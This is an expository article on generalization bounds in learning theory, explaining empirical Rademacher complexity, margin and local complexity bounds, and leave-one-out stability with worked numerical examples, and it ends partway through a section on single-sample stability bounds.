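# Empirical Rademacher complexity and leave-one-out stability as generalization bounds, and where they become loose or vacuous

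## What a generalization bound is and how one is judged

A generalization bound is an inequality that gives an upper limit on how often a trained model is wrong on data outside its training set. Such bounds come from statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis from the late 1960s and by Leslie Valiant from 1984. Early bounds depended only on the richness of the family of functions the model came from. Two later kinds also use the training data. One uses empirical Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random labels on the training sample. The other uses leave-one-out stability, which measures how much the result changes when one training example is removed. Both give valid limits, but for large neural networks the limits are often too high to be useful.

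### The setting

The usual setting is classification. Each example consists of an input, such as a photograph, and its correct label. All examples, including future ones, come independently from the same unknown probability distribution. A learning algorithm takes a training set of n examples and returns a model, which is a function h from inputs to labels.

The true error of h, written L(h), is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example from the distribution. The training error, L_S(h), is the fraction of the training set S that h mislabels. The generalization gap is the true error minus the training error. A developer can compute the training error but not the true error, and so has to infer the second from the first.

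For a function chosen before the data arrive, the training error is an average of n independent hits and misses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, guarantees that with 1,000 examples this average is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true error at least 95% of the time. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi stress in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* that the guarantee fails once the choice of function depends on the data. In learning, the choice always depends on the data, because the same sample is used both to fit the model and to estimate its error (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

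The resulting bias can be large. Suppose a thousand models each answer yes-or-no questions by coin flip, and a developer tests them all on the same 20 examples. Any particular model has about a 0.6% chance of making four mistakes or fewer, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is more than 99%. A developer who keeps the best model will almost certainly see a training error of 20% or less, even though its true error is 50%.

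A richer family of predictors can widen the gap between training error and true error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe a predictor of whether papayas are tasty that stores the label of every fruit in the training set and answers "not tasty" for all others. Its training error is zero, but its true error is 1/2 because half of the fruit in their example is tasty.

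### The usual form of a bound

A typical bound reads: with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + C

Here C is a penalty for using S to choose h. It may depend on n, the family of functions, the training data or the algorithm, and bounds differ mainly in which of these they use. C generally shrinks as n grows, commonly in proportion to 1/√n.

δ is a small number, often 0.05, that the developer picks to allow for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative training set. For example, a visitor to an island where 70% of the papayas are good may happen to taste only bad ones. The probability refers to the draw of the training set, before anyone has seen it, and not to the chance that a particular finished model is bad.

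The simplest penalty covers a family of N functions, and its derivation takes three steps. For one fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality caps the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε at exp(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the N functions is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, N·exp(−2nε²). Setting that sum equal to δ and solving for ε gives

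C = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The bound now holds for all N functions at once, so it holds for whichever one the algorithm picks, despite the bias in that function's training error. Uniform convergence means that training error is close to true error for every function in a family simultaneously. For the thousand coin-flippers and δ = 0.05, C is about 0.50, so a training error of 20% gives an upper limit of 70% on the true error. This limit is correct but useless, because flipping a coin has an error of only 50%.

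### Three benchmarks

The inequality above compares true error with training error. Other results compare true error with the best possible error, which can mean at least three things.

Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs, each with a fixed label of plus or minus. A fair coin flip for each input determined its label, giving six pluses and four minuses. A learning algorithm receives only five labelled examples, drawn at random with replacement.

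The Bayes-optimal predictor is the best predictor for someone who knows the distribution. Here, knowing the distribution means having the secret list, so the Bayes-optimal error is 0. If one label in ten were flipped at random, the Bayes-optimal error would be 10%, because even someone with the list could not predict the flips.

A class is the family of functions the algorithm must choose from, and its best member depends on which functions it contains. If the class holds only "always plus" and "always minus", the best member is "always plus", with an error of 40%. If it holds all 1,024 ways to label ten inputs, the best member is the secret list again, with an error of 0.

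Even the best algorithm that receives only five examples does far worse than the list. A fresh input is missing from the five examples with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The examples give no information about the label of a missing input, so any algorithm gets half of these labels wrong on average. The best achievable error is therefore about 29.5%, and a rule that stores the training labels and guesses the rest achieves it.

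That last figure is an average over all the lists the coin might have produced. Without the averaging, an algorithm that ignored its data and happened to output the right list would score 0. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) also averages over a random choice of problem, and measures excess error against the optimal algorithm instead of the best model in some class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a worst-case counterpart, the No-Free-Lunch theorem. For every algorithm given m examples from a set of 2m equally likely points, there is a labelling of the points on which its expected error is at least 1/4, although a perfect predictor exists.

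Two learning rules show how the benchmarks interact. The first always predicts the same label, whichever label makes fewer training mistakes. The second stores the training labels and guesses on inputs it has not seen.

| After five examples | Best constant answer | Store and guess |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the class | 2 | 1,024 |
| Error of the best function in the class | 40% | 0% |
| Average training error | 29.8% | 0% |
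| Average true error | 46.3% | 29.5% |

The constant rule's error is within about 6 points of the lowest in its class, but even the best function in that class predicts poorly. The storing rule's error is nearly 30 points above the lowest in its class, which no algorithm could beat. Learning theorists call the gap between a rule's error and the lowest error in its class the estimation error. The approximation error is the gap between that lowest error and the error of the Bayes-optimal predictor.

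The table also shows the difference between a small generalization gap and a low true error, which people often confuse. The storing rule has the larger gap, 29.5 points against about 17, but the lower true error. A small gap means only that the training error is close to the true error, which may still be high.

### Tight, loose and vacuous

A bound is tight when it lies close to the true error, loose when it is valid but well above it, and vacuous when it is no lower than the error of random guessing. In the ten-input example, the bound goes from vacuous to loose to tight as data accumulate. With δ = 0.05 and the class of 1,024 functions, the penalty after five examples is 99.6%, which is vacuous because random guessing is wrong half the time. After 50 examples it is 31.5%, which is informative but very loose, because the storing rule's average true error has by then fallen to about 0.3%.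 After 5,000 examples it is 3.2%.

For real models the true error is unknown, so researchers compare a bound with the error on a separate test set. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several such comparisons. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues has a test error of about 1.4% and a bound of about 2.3%, which is tight. Also on MNIST, a bound by Zhou and colleagues is about 46% for a network with a test error of about 1%. For a plain feedforward network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the paper's own method gives a bound of 95.5%, while the test error is 44.6%. That bound is vacuous, because random guessing among ten classes is wrong only 90% of the time.

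Papers differ on when a bound counts as vacuous. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) uses random guessing as the threshold, as this report does. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) reports a common, weaker requirement that the bound be under 100%, which the 95.5% figure would meet. The choice matters most in two-class problems, where a bound of 70% meets the weaker requirement but is still above the 50% error of random guessing.

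A tight bound does not mean the model is accurate, either. Göring and colleagues also bounded the error of a classifier built on the outputs of a network with random, untrained weights. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, and the bound was 65.8%.

### Three uses

People want bounds for different purposes, and a bound can serve one well and another badly.

Certifying a model means guaranteeing that its error is below some number. The guarantee is useful only if the theorem's assumptions hold and the number is low enough to act on. It covers only data from the same distribution as the training set. For certification alone, a bound should also be compared with testing on held-out data, examples that the developer keeps out of training, which is hard to improve on.

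Explaining why a model works is different from measuring how well it works. Gastpar and colleagues see a held-out set as a measurement after the fact that gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes, whereas a good bound should predict how algorithms behave across many conditions. They consider tightness necessary for this, though it hardly seems sufficient. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, report a concern that researchers who optimize a bound for its numerical value may lose the qualitative insight.

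A bound's value matters least when the bound is used to rank candidate models. Even a bound of 300% would work if it rose and fell with the true error as the developer changed the model. Many bounds don't do this. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, a measure of weight size that appears in some bounds. With the Adam optimizer, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to between 100,000 and 1,000,000, but the test error barely changed.

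Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven requirements for a generalization bound. The predicted error should track the difficulty of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture and the optimizer. It should also be close to the real error, efficient to compute and rigorously proved. They add that the right trade-off depends on the application. For instance, someone searching over architectures may care more about the trend across architectures than about a proof.

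### Two routes to a penalty

One way to set the penalty is to make it large enough for the bound to hold for every function in the class at once. This approach is called uniform convergence, and the count of N functions above is its crudest version. Most classes of interest are infinite, so a finer measure has to replace the count, and empirical Rademacher complexity is one such measure. The class of all functions shows the weakness of this approach. For any training set, it contains a function that is right on every training example and wrong everywhere else. The penalty must cover that function too, even if no sensible algorithm would ever return it.

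The alternative is to base the bound on how strongly the algorithm's output depends on any one training example. If removing an example hardly changes the model, then training on that example contributed little to the model's success on it, and the training error is a fair guide to the error on new data. Leave-one-out stability makes this argument precise.

Gastpar and colleagues show why the algorithm matters with an extreme case, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same function from an enormous class. The uniform-convergence penalty is huge because the class is so large, but the stability penalty is zero. Zero is the right penalty because the data played no part in choosing the function, so its training error is an unbiased estimate of its error on new data. The function may still perform terribly, but then its training error will be high too.

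Both approaches are harder to apply to modern neural networks because these networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have far more parameters than training examples. Such a network can often interpolate, or fit every training label exactly, including wrong ones. Feldman notes that deep learning typically reaches 95 to 100% accuracy on the training set even when test accuracy is only 50 to 80%, and that the same algorithms fit more than 90% of the labels in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, even after all the labels are replaced with random ones.

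An interpolating model has zero training error whether or not it predicts well, so the bound equals the penalty. Classical penalties are small only when the capacity of the class, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary data, is well below n. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, observes that once capacity is comparable to n the bound becomes tautological, no more informative than the fact that an error rate cannot exceed 1. Yet interpolating models often predict about as well as the best models available. Leroux and Marcus (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, describe uniform bounds over a network's entire parameter space as vacuous in this regime. The recent work they survey recovers usable guarantees by covering only the part of that space that training visits.

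## Empirical Rademacher complexity

The penalty for a finite class grows with the logarithm of the number of functions, so it is infinite for a class with one function for every possible threshold, where each function outputs plus up to its threshold and minus beyond it. But many of these functions give identical answers on any given training sample. Empirical Rademacher complexity accounts for this overlap by measuring how well the class can fit random labels on that sample. If the class can fit random labels well, a good fit to the real labels is weak evidence that a function will predict well on new data.

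Koltchinskii proposed the idea in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* (2001) because older penalties had to hold for every possible distribution and were often much too large for the actual one. The chapter notes in the standard textbook *Foundations of Machine Learning* (Mohri et al., 2018) also credit Panchenko, Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi with early work on it.

### Definition

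Take a class H of functions that answer +1 or −1, and the inputs x₁, …, xₙ of a training sample S. Toss a fair coin for each input to get signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1. These are Rademacher variables, which take their name from the mathematician Hans Rademacher. The empirical Rademacher complexity of H on S is

R̂_S(H) = E_σ [ sup_{h ∈ H} (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

The average (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) is the correlation between a function's answers and the random signs. It is 1 when every answer matches its sign, 0 when half of them do and −1 when none do. The supremum, sup, is the highest correlation that any function in the class reaches, and E_σ is the average of that value over all draws of the signs, with the inputs held fixed. Averaging over samples as well gives the plain Rademacher complexity, R_n(H).

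A function that gets a fraction e of the random labels wrong has a correlation of 1 − 2e with those labels. The complexity is therefore 1 minus twice the lowest error that the class reaches on random labels, averaged over draws of the labels.

In the ten-input example, the rules "always plus" and "always minus" have a complexity of 0.375 on any five examples. The better of the two gets 31.25% of five random labels wrong on average, and 1 − 2 × 0.3125 is 0.375. The class of all labelings has a complexity of 1 if the five inputs are all different, because it then contains a function that matches any five labels. If one input occurs twice, the complexity falls to 0.8, because no function can give the same input two different labels.

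### From the definition to a bound

Let Φ(S) be the largest generalization gap among functions in H on the sample S. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* derives an upper bound on Φ(S) in four steps.

Φ(S) is usually close to its own average. Replacing one training example changes each function's training error by at most 1/n, so it changes Φ by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any quantity that depends only slightly on each example. It gives, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

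Φ(S) ≤ E[Φ] + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The average E[Φ] still contains true errors, which nobody can compute. The proof removes them by imagining a second sample S′ of n examples from the same distribution. Theorists call it a ghost sample, because nobody ever collects it. The true error of h is its average error over all possible ghost samples, so

E[Φ] ≤ E_{S,S′} [ sup_{h ∈ H} (L_{S′}(h) − L_S(h)) ]

This is an inequality because the right-hand side uses the worst function for each ghost sample, while the left-hand side uses one function for all of them.

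Exchanging the i-th examples of S and S′ leaves the expectation unchanged because the two samples have the same distribution. Tossing a coin for each i to decide whether to exchange them multiplies the i-th term of the difference by a random sign. The largest value of the difference is at most the sum of two largest values, one for S′ and one for S. Each of these is, on average, the Rademacher complexity of the errors that functions in H make, so E[Φ] is at most twice that complexity. The error of h on an input x with label y is (1 − y·h(x))/2, so the complexity of the errors is half that of H, and therefore E[Φ] ≤ R_n(H).

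R_n(H) is an average over samples, and a developer has only one. But changing one example moves the complexity of the errors by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again, and the value on S is within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the average with probability at least 1 − δ/2. This deviation counts twice, because the bound contains twice the complexity of the errors. Together with the deviation from the first step it makes three. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

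L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + R̂_S(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises it only to 2.6 points. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is 12.9 points, which is too large for many purposes even before adding the complexity term.

R̂_S(H) depends on the training inputs and the class but not on the labels, so the penalty is the same whether the labels follow a simple rule or are random. Only the training error can differ between the two cases, and it is zero in both if the model interpolates.

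Papers define the complexity in slightly different ways, so their constants are not interchangeable. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) multiplies the sum by 2 and takes its absolute value. A class that fits every labeling then has a complexity of 2, and the bound adds half the complexity. Koltchinskii multiplies the errors, instead of the answers, by the random signs, which gives about 1/2 for the same class, and adds twice the complexity. All three conventions give such a class a penalty of about 1.

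### Finite classes

For N functions with values +1 and −1, Massart's lemma gives

R̂_S(H) ≤ √(2 ln N / n)

The proof starts from M, the largest of the N sums Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ). For any positive number t, exp(t·E[M]) is at most E[exp(tM)], which is at most the sum over all N functions of E[exp(t Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ))]. Each of these N terms is at most exp(t²n/2), because the signs are independent. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tn/2. The best choice of t, √(2 ln N / n), makes the right-hand side √(2n ln N), and dividing by n gives the lemma. For a million functions and 50,000 examples, the bound is 2.4%.

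N can be the number of different labelings of the sample rather than the size of the class, because two functions that agree on all n training inputs contribute the same sum. The threshold class is infinite, but it can label 50,000 distinct points on a line in only 50,001 ways, so the lemma limits its complexity to 2.1%. The exact value is about 0.7%, which follows from a standard formula for the expected maximum of a random walk, since moving the threshold along the line adds up the random signs one at a time. The lemma's bound is about three times too high here because it doesn't account for the similarity between labelings, where neighbouring thresholds disagree about only one point.

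An older measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. It limits the number of labelings of any sample, and therefore the empirical Rademacher complexity, but it doesn't depend on the data. An exercise in Mohri et al. compares two classes of VC dimension 1. One contains "always plus" and "always minus", and the other contains "always minus" and a function that differs from it on a single training input. Any penalty that uses only the VC dimension is the same for both classes, but on 50,000 examples their complexities are about 0.0036 and 0.00002, a ratio of nearly 180.

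### Linear functions with bounded weights

A linear function multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, f(x) = w·x. Suppose the weight vector w has length at most B and every input has length at most R. Then

R̂_S ≤ BR/√n

The proof starts from the identity Σᵢ σᵢ(w·xᵢ) = w·(Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ). The best w of length B points in the same direction as Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, so the highest value is B times the length of that vector. Its average length is at most the square root of its average squared length. Expanding the square gives cross terms σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), which average to zero because the signs are independent. This leaves the sum of the squared input lengths, which is at most nR². The average length is therefore at most √n·R, and multiplying by B and dividing by n gives the bound BR/√n. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) contains a computer-checked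 version of this proof.

With R = 1, B = 10 and n = 50,000, the bound BR/√n is 0.045. It does not depend on the number of features. It is also close to the true value, because the only inexact step replaces an average length with the root of the average squared length, and Khintchine's inequality, a classical result on random signs, limits the loss there to a factor of √2. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) proves upper and lower bounds for a family of ways to measure the size of w. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues, 2019) computes the complexity exactly for random inputs with many features, and the result equals BR/√n in the limit.

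This limit applies to the numbers w·x, but a classifier uses only their sign. Shrinking w a thousandfold makes the complexity of these numbers tiny but changes no classification. The norm can help only if the bound also accounts for how far each w·x is from zero. The margin of a training example, y(w·x), is positive when the sign is right and large when w·x is also far from zero.

The standard device is the ramp loss. For a chosen width γ, it charges 1 for a margin of zero or less and nothing for a margin of γ or more, and it falls in a straight line between the two. It is never below the error, so a limit on the average ramp loss also limits the error. It changes by at most 1/γ per unit of margin, and a result known as the contraction lemma, which Sharan, in *Rademacher Complexity, Stability*, states among other rules for combining classes, limits its complexity to 1/γ times that of the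 linear functions. With the factor of 2 from the ghost-sample argument, which no longer cancels, the bound becomes

L(h) ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2BR/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The developer has to fix γ before seeing the data. Take B = R = 1, γ = 0.1, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. If every training example has a margin of at least 0.1, the true error is at most about 10.8% (8.94% + 1.82%). With γ = 0.018 instead, the bound is above 50% even if every example has a margin of at least 0.018, so it is vacuous for two classes. When w has length 1, a margin of at least γ on every example leaves an empty gap at least 2γ wide between the positive and negative examples. *crash course on learning theory part 2* (2015) also connects the length of w to a geometric margin.

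Bartlett and Mendelson's original margin theorem gives a bound of 71.5% for the same four numbers. It depends on B, γ and n in the same way, but its constants make the complexity term twice as large and the confidence term about thirty times as large.

The margin bound for a classifier also depends on which norm defines the class around it. Sharan's notes also cover linear functions whose absolute weights sum to at most B₁. Their complexity is at most B₁·X·√(2 ln(2d)/n), where d is the number of features and X is the largest absolute value of any feature. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each +1 or −1, and the label is the majority vote of nine of them. A classifier with weight 1 on those nine features and 0 on the rest always has a margin of at least 1. With 50,000 examples, the margin bound for this classifier is about 38% if the class limits the sum of absolute weights (B₁ = 9), but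 above 100% if it limits their Euclidean length (B = 3, R = 100).

### Classes that fit every labeling

A class with a single function has a complexity of 0, because the function's correlation with random signs averages to zero. If a class can produce every possible labeling of the sample, some function in it always matches the random signs perfectly, so the complexity is 1. With 50,000 examples and zero training error, the bound for such a class is 101.8%, which is vacuous.

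Even simple classes reach this point if the inputs have enough features. Abbara and colleagues relate the complexity to the Gardner capacity from statistical physics, which is the number of random labels per feature that a model can fit. For linear classifiers on random inputs, the capacity is 2. With n examples and d features, the complexity therefore stays at about 1 until n exceeds 2d, and then falls roughly in proportion to √(d/n). With 50,000 examples, a linear classifier on 25,000 or more random features gets a vacuous bound. Large neural networks also get vacuous bounds, because they can fit random labels on real photographs.

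### Estimating the complexity

The definition lets one estimate empirical Rademacher complexity by replacing the training labels with coin flips, training on them, and averaging 1 minus twice the training error over repeated sets of coin flips. Koltchinskii proved that computing his version of the penalty amounts to minimizing the training error on a randomly relabeled sample.

Computing the exact value would take a fit for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of signs. That is about a million fits for 20 examples, and for 50,000 examples the number of fits has more than 15,000 digits. Bartlett and Mendelson proved that one fit, using a single sample and a single draw of signs, usually gives a value close to the expected complexity. With 50,000 examples, the value is within about 0.012 of the expected complexity, on the scale used here, with probability at least 95%.

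The harder problem is finding the function in the class that best fits the random labels. For some classes this is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. If training stops short of the best function, the complexity estimate is too low, and a penalty that is too low invalidates the bound. The complexity is certainly near 1 if a network fits random labels perfectly, but a poor fit doesn't show that the complexity is low. For example, if the network gets 40% of the labels wrong, the estimate is 0.2, but a better optimizer might have found a function with a much higher correlation.

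The maximum discrepancy, a close relative, is the largest difference between a function's errors on the two halves of the sample. Computing it takes a single fit to the sample with the labels of one half flipped, and that fit also has to be exact.

Theorists usually derive an upper limit by hand instead of fitting, as in Massart's lemma and the norm bound. For more complicated classes, Bartlett and Mendelson build the limit up from simpler parts. Taking weighted averages of functions in a class doesn't increase its complexity, so a weighted vote of a thousand simple classifiers has no larger a penalty than one of them, as long as the bound uses the margin of the vote. In a decision tree, a leaf that few training examples reach adds at most the fraction of examples that reach it to the penalty. Their limit for two-layer neural networks with bounded weights grows only with the square root of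 the logarithm of the number of input features. It contains an unspecified constant, so it shows how the penalty scales but gives no percentage for a particular network.

### Local Rademacher complexity

Penalties of this type shrink no faster than 1/√n. Even a class containing only the classifiers "always plus" and "always minus" has a complexity of about 0.8/√n. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, attribute this to measuring complexity over the whole class, when a learning algorithm will probably return a function from the small part of the class with low error.

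The error of a function is also easier to estimate when it is low. With 50,000 examples, training error typically deviates from true error by 0.22 percentage points for a function that is wrong half the time, and by 0.04 points for one that is wrong 1% of the time. A penalty large enough for the first function is therefore larger than the second needs.

Local Rademacher complexity is the Rademacher complexity of only those functions whose error, or variance, is at most some level r. Choosing r seems circular, because nobody knows in advance how low the error will be. *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning* (Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2000) solves this by computing a bound with the whole class, discarding the functions whose error exceeds it, and repeating with the rest.

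Suppose the errors of functions with error at most r have a complexity of √(rd/n), a typical form for a class with d adjustable parameters. With d = 100 and n = 50,000, and ignoring constants, the whole class (r = 1) gives an error limit of 4.5%. Putting r = 4.5% into the formula gives 0.9%, and the next rounds give 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.2%. The sequence settles at the fixed point r\*, where r = √(rd/n), so r\* = d/n, or 0.2%. The penalty now shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, which theorists call a fast rate.

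The repeated procedure assumed that some function in the class makes no errors at all. The 2005 paper does without this assumption. In one version of its theorem, for any number K > 1 fixed in advance, every function satisfies

L(h) ≤ (K/(K−1))·L_S(h) + 6K·r\* + (11 + 5K)·ln(1/δ)/n

For the example above, with K = 2 and δ = 0.05, the true error is at most 2.5% plus twice the training error. The ordinary bound, which uses the expected complexity of the whole class, is the training error plus 9.5%. A more general version of the theorem in *Local Rademacher complexities* has a constant of 704 in place of 6, and the penalty comes to 282%. Fast rates therefore don't guarantee a useful bound at realistic sample sizes.

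The factor in front of the training error also matters unless that error is zero. At a training error of 30%, even the best choice of K gives an upper bound of 43%, compared with 39.5% from the ordinary bound. When no function has low error, theorists instead study the difference in error between each function and the best one in the class. Fast rates then require the variance of this difference to be at most a constant times its average.

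Whether that holds depends on the noise. Suppose the class contains the Bayes-optimal predictor and one label in ten is flipped at random. A function that disagrees with the optimal predictor on 1% of inputs has an excess error of 0.8%, because on those inputs the optimal predictor is right 90% of the time and the function is right 10% of the time. The variance is at most 1%, so the constant is 1.25. If the better answer is right only 51% of the time, the constant is 50, and at exactly 50% no constant works. Fast rates also hold for squared error when the functions are bounded and the class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization* (2006) derives bounds for these differences in loss, some computable from the data, that shrink at the correct rate in many examples.

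Localization does not help a class that fits every labeling. For any r up to one half, some function in the class with a training error of at most r makes all its allowed mistakes on points whose random signs are positive, so the complexity of the errors is r. Each round of the procedure therefore returns a limit at least as large as the one it started with.

### Where the derivation loses accuracy

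The looseness that comes from using upper bounds on the complexity is the easiest to avoid, because anyone who can solve the fitting problem exactly can measure the complexity directly. Massart's lemma gave three times the true complexity for thresholds, while the norm bound for linear functions gives at most √2 times the true complexity.

The two uses of McDiarmid's inequality add the last term of the bound, which depends only on n and δ. With 50,000 examples, this term is 1.8 percentage points. If the average complexity R_n(H) is known, one use is enough, and the term falls to 0.5 points. For a small class, the term can exceed the rest of the bound. For example, the class containing only "always plus" and "always minus" has a complexity of just 0.36 points with 50,000 examples.

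The ghost sample and the random signs loosen the bound by a constant factor. For N functions, the complexity route gives a penalty of √(2 ln N/n), twice the √(ln N/2n) from a union bound, leaving aside the confidence terms. Abbara and colleagues give an informal reason to expect a factor of two. The worst case for learning is purely random labels, where the true error is 1/2 whatever the algorithm does. The gap is then 1/2 minus the training error on random labels, which is half the complexity, while the bound uses all of it.

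Koltchinskii's paper also gives a lower bound, which limits this loss. On average, the largest difference between training and true error in the class, in either direction, is at least a quarter of the penalty, minus 1/(2√n). When the complexity is near 1, some function in the class therefore has a training error that differs from its true error by about 25 percentage points or more. A more careful proof might improve the constant, but no proof could make the penalty small and still have it hold for every function.

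No such limit applies to the first step, which replaces the returned function's generalization gap with the largest gap in the class. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that a complex class may contain functions that generalize well. The penalty is the same whether an algorithm returns only those functions or the one that generalizes worst.

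## Leave-one-out stability

Stability bounds depend on how removing one training example affects the algorithm's output, so they don't have to cover the worst function in a class. The idea comes from work on nearest-neighbor rules in the 1970s, and *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) extended it to learning algorithms in general.

### Four kinds of stability

A_S denotes the model that an algorithm returns from the training set S, and S∖i denotes S without its i-th example zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ). The loss ℓ(h, z) of a model h on an example z lies between 0 and 1. For a classifier, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

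The strongest notion is uniform stability. An algorithm has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_{S∖i}, z)| ≤ β for every S, every i and every z

Uniform stability must hold for all possible training sets and test examples, including ones that the distribution would never produce. In return, it gives a bound on the generalization gap that fails only with exponentially small probability. But it is useless for the plain error of a classifier, where the loss can only change by 0 or 1. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, note that a two-class rule with uniform stability below 1 must return the same function whatever the data. This is because exchanging examples one at a time turns any training set into any other, and no single exchange may change a prediction. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality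 for L_q Stable Learning Rules*, add that uniform stability cannot be estimated from a finite sample, because it is a worst case over all samples.

Hypothesis stability replaces the worst case with an average over training sets and over a fresh example z:

E_{S,z} |ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_{S∖i}, z)| ≤ β

Leave-one-out stability guarantees that the leave-one-out error is close to the true error. The leave-one-out error is found by training a model on all the examples but one, measuring its error on the omitted example, and averaging over every choice of omitted example. It typically differs from the true error by an amount of order √(β + 1/n), where β is the stability parameter and n is the number of training examples.

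Cross-validation leave-one-out stability measures the change on the removed example itself:

E_S |ℓ(A_S, zᵢ) − ℓ(A_{S∖i}, zᵢ)| ≤ β

Bousquet and Elisseeff call this pointwise hypothesis stability. If an algorithm has both this and hypothesis stability, its training error is also typically within order √(β + 1/n) of its true error.

Average leave-one-out stability drops the absolute value, so that increases and decreases in loss can cancel:

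E_S [ℓ(A_{S∖i}, zᵢ) − ℓ(A_S, zᵢ)] ≤ β

It limits only the expected gap, and leaves open how far the gap on one particular sample may be from that expectation.

Uniform stability implies the other three, and the cross-validation version implies the average one. Hypothesis stability implies neither of them. One rule in Kutin and Niyogi's paper stores the training labels and predicts plus everywhere else. If the inputs are spread continuously between 0 and 1, a fresh input almost never coincides with a stored one, so removing an example changes nothing on fresh inputs, and the hypothesis stability is 0. If 30% of the labels are minus, the true error is 30%, which the leave-one-out error estimates accurately, but the training error is 0. Removing a minus example makes the rule wrong on that example, so its cross-validation leave-one-out stability is 0.3.

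The same rule is a counterexample for error stability, an even weaker condition that requires only that the model's true error barely change when one example is removed. Here the true error stays at 30% whichever example is removed.

### The memorization score and the generalization gap

Feldman's 2019 paper defines a score for how far a model's success on a training example depends on having that example in the training set:

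mem(i) = P[A_S(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − P[A_{S∖i}(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

The probabilities are over randomness in the algorithm, such as the initial weights of a network. The score is 1 if the model is always right on the example when trained with it and always wrong when trained without it. The score is 0 if including the example in training doesn't change the probability that the model is right on it.

The average score equals the expected generalization gap, apart from a small correction. The proof starts by replacing each probability of a right answer with 1 minus the probability of a wrong one:

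mem(i) = P[A_{S∖i}(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] − P[A_S(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Averaging over the n examples turns the first term into the leave-one-out error, L_loo(S), and the second into the training error, with both averaged over the algorithm's randomness:

(1/n) Σᵢ mem(i) = L_loo(S) − L_S(A_S)

This holds for every single sample, with no assumption about where the data come from. The next step does need independent examples. The model A_{S∖i} has never seen zᵢ, so its expected error on zᵢ is the expected true error of a model trained on n − 1 examples. Write L̄ₙ₋₁ for that quantity and L̄ₙ for the same with n examples. Then

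E[(1/n) Σᵢ mem(i)] = L̄ₙ₋₁ − E[L_S(A_S)]

Adding and subtracting L̄ₙ gives

E[(1/n) Σᵢ mem(i)] = (L̄ₙ − E[L_S(A_S)]) + (L̄ₙ₋₁ − L̄ₙ)

The first bracket is the expected generalization gap. The second is how much the n-th example lowers the expected true error, usually a tiny amount when n is large.

The formula holds in the ten-input example, where the correction is not tiny. The rule that stores labels and guesses on unseen inputs has a score of 1/2 on an example whose input occurs once in the sample, and 0 on one whose input is repeated. With five examples, an example's input is absent from the other four with probability 0.9⁴, so the average score is 0.9⁴/2, or 32.8%. The fifth example lowers the error by 3.3 points, and subtracting this from the average score gives the gap of 29.5%.

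Bousquet and Elisseeff prove a version without the correction by replacing an example instead of removing it. If one model is trained on S and another on S with a fresh example z′ in place of zᵢ, the expected gap is the average of the first model's loss on z′ minus the second model's loss on z′.

The identity means that an algorithm with a large expected gap cannot be stable on its own training examples in any of the senses above. For an interpolating model, whose training error is zero, the average score equals the leave-one-out error.

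### A bound for a single sample

A developer has only one sample, and the generalization gap on that sample may be far from its expectation. Bousquet and Elisseeff bound the difference with McDiarmid's inequality, which also gave the last term of the Rademacher bound.

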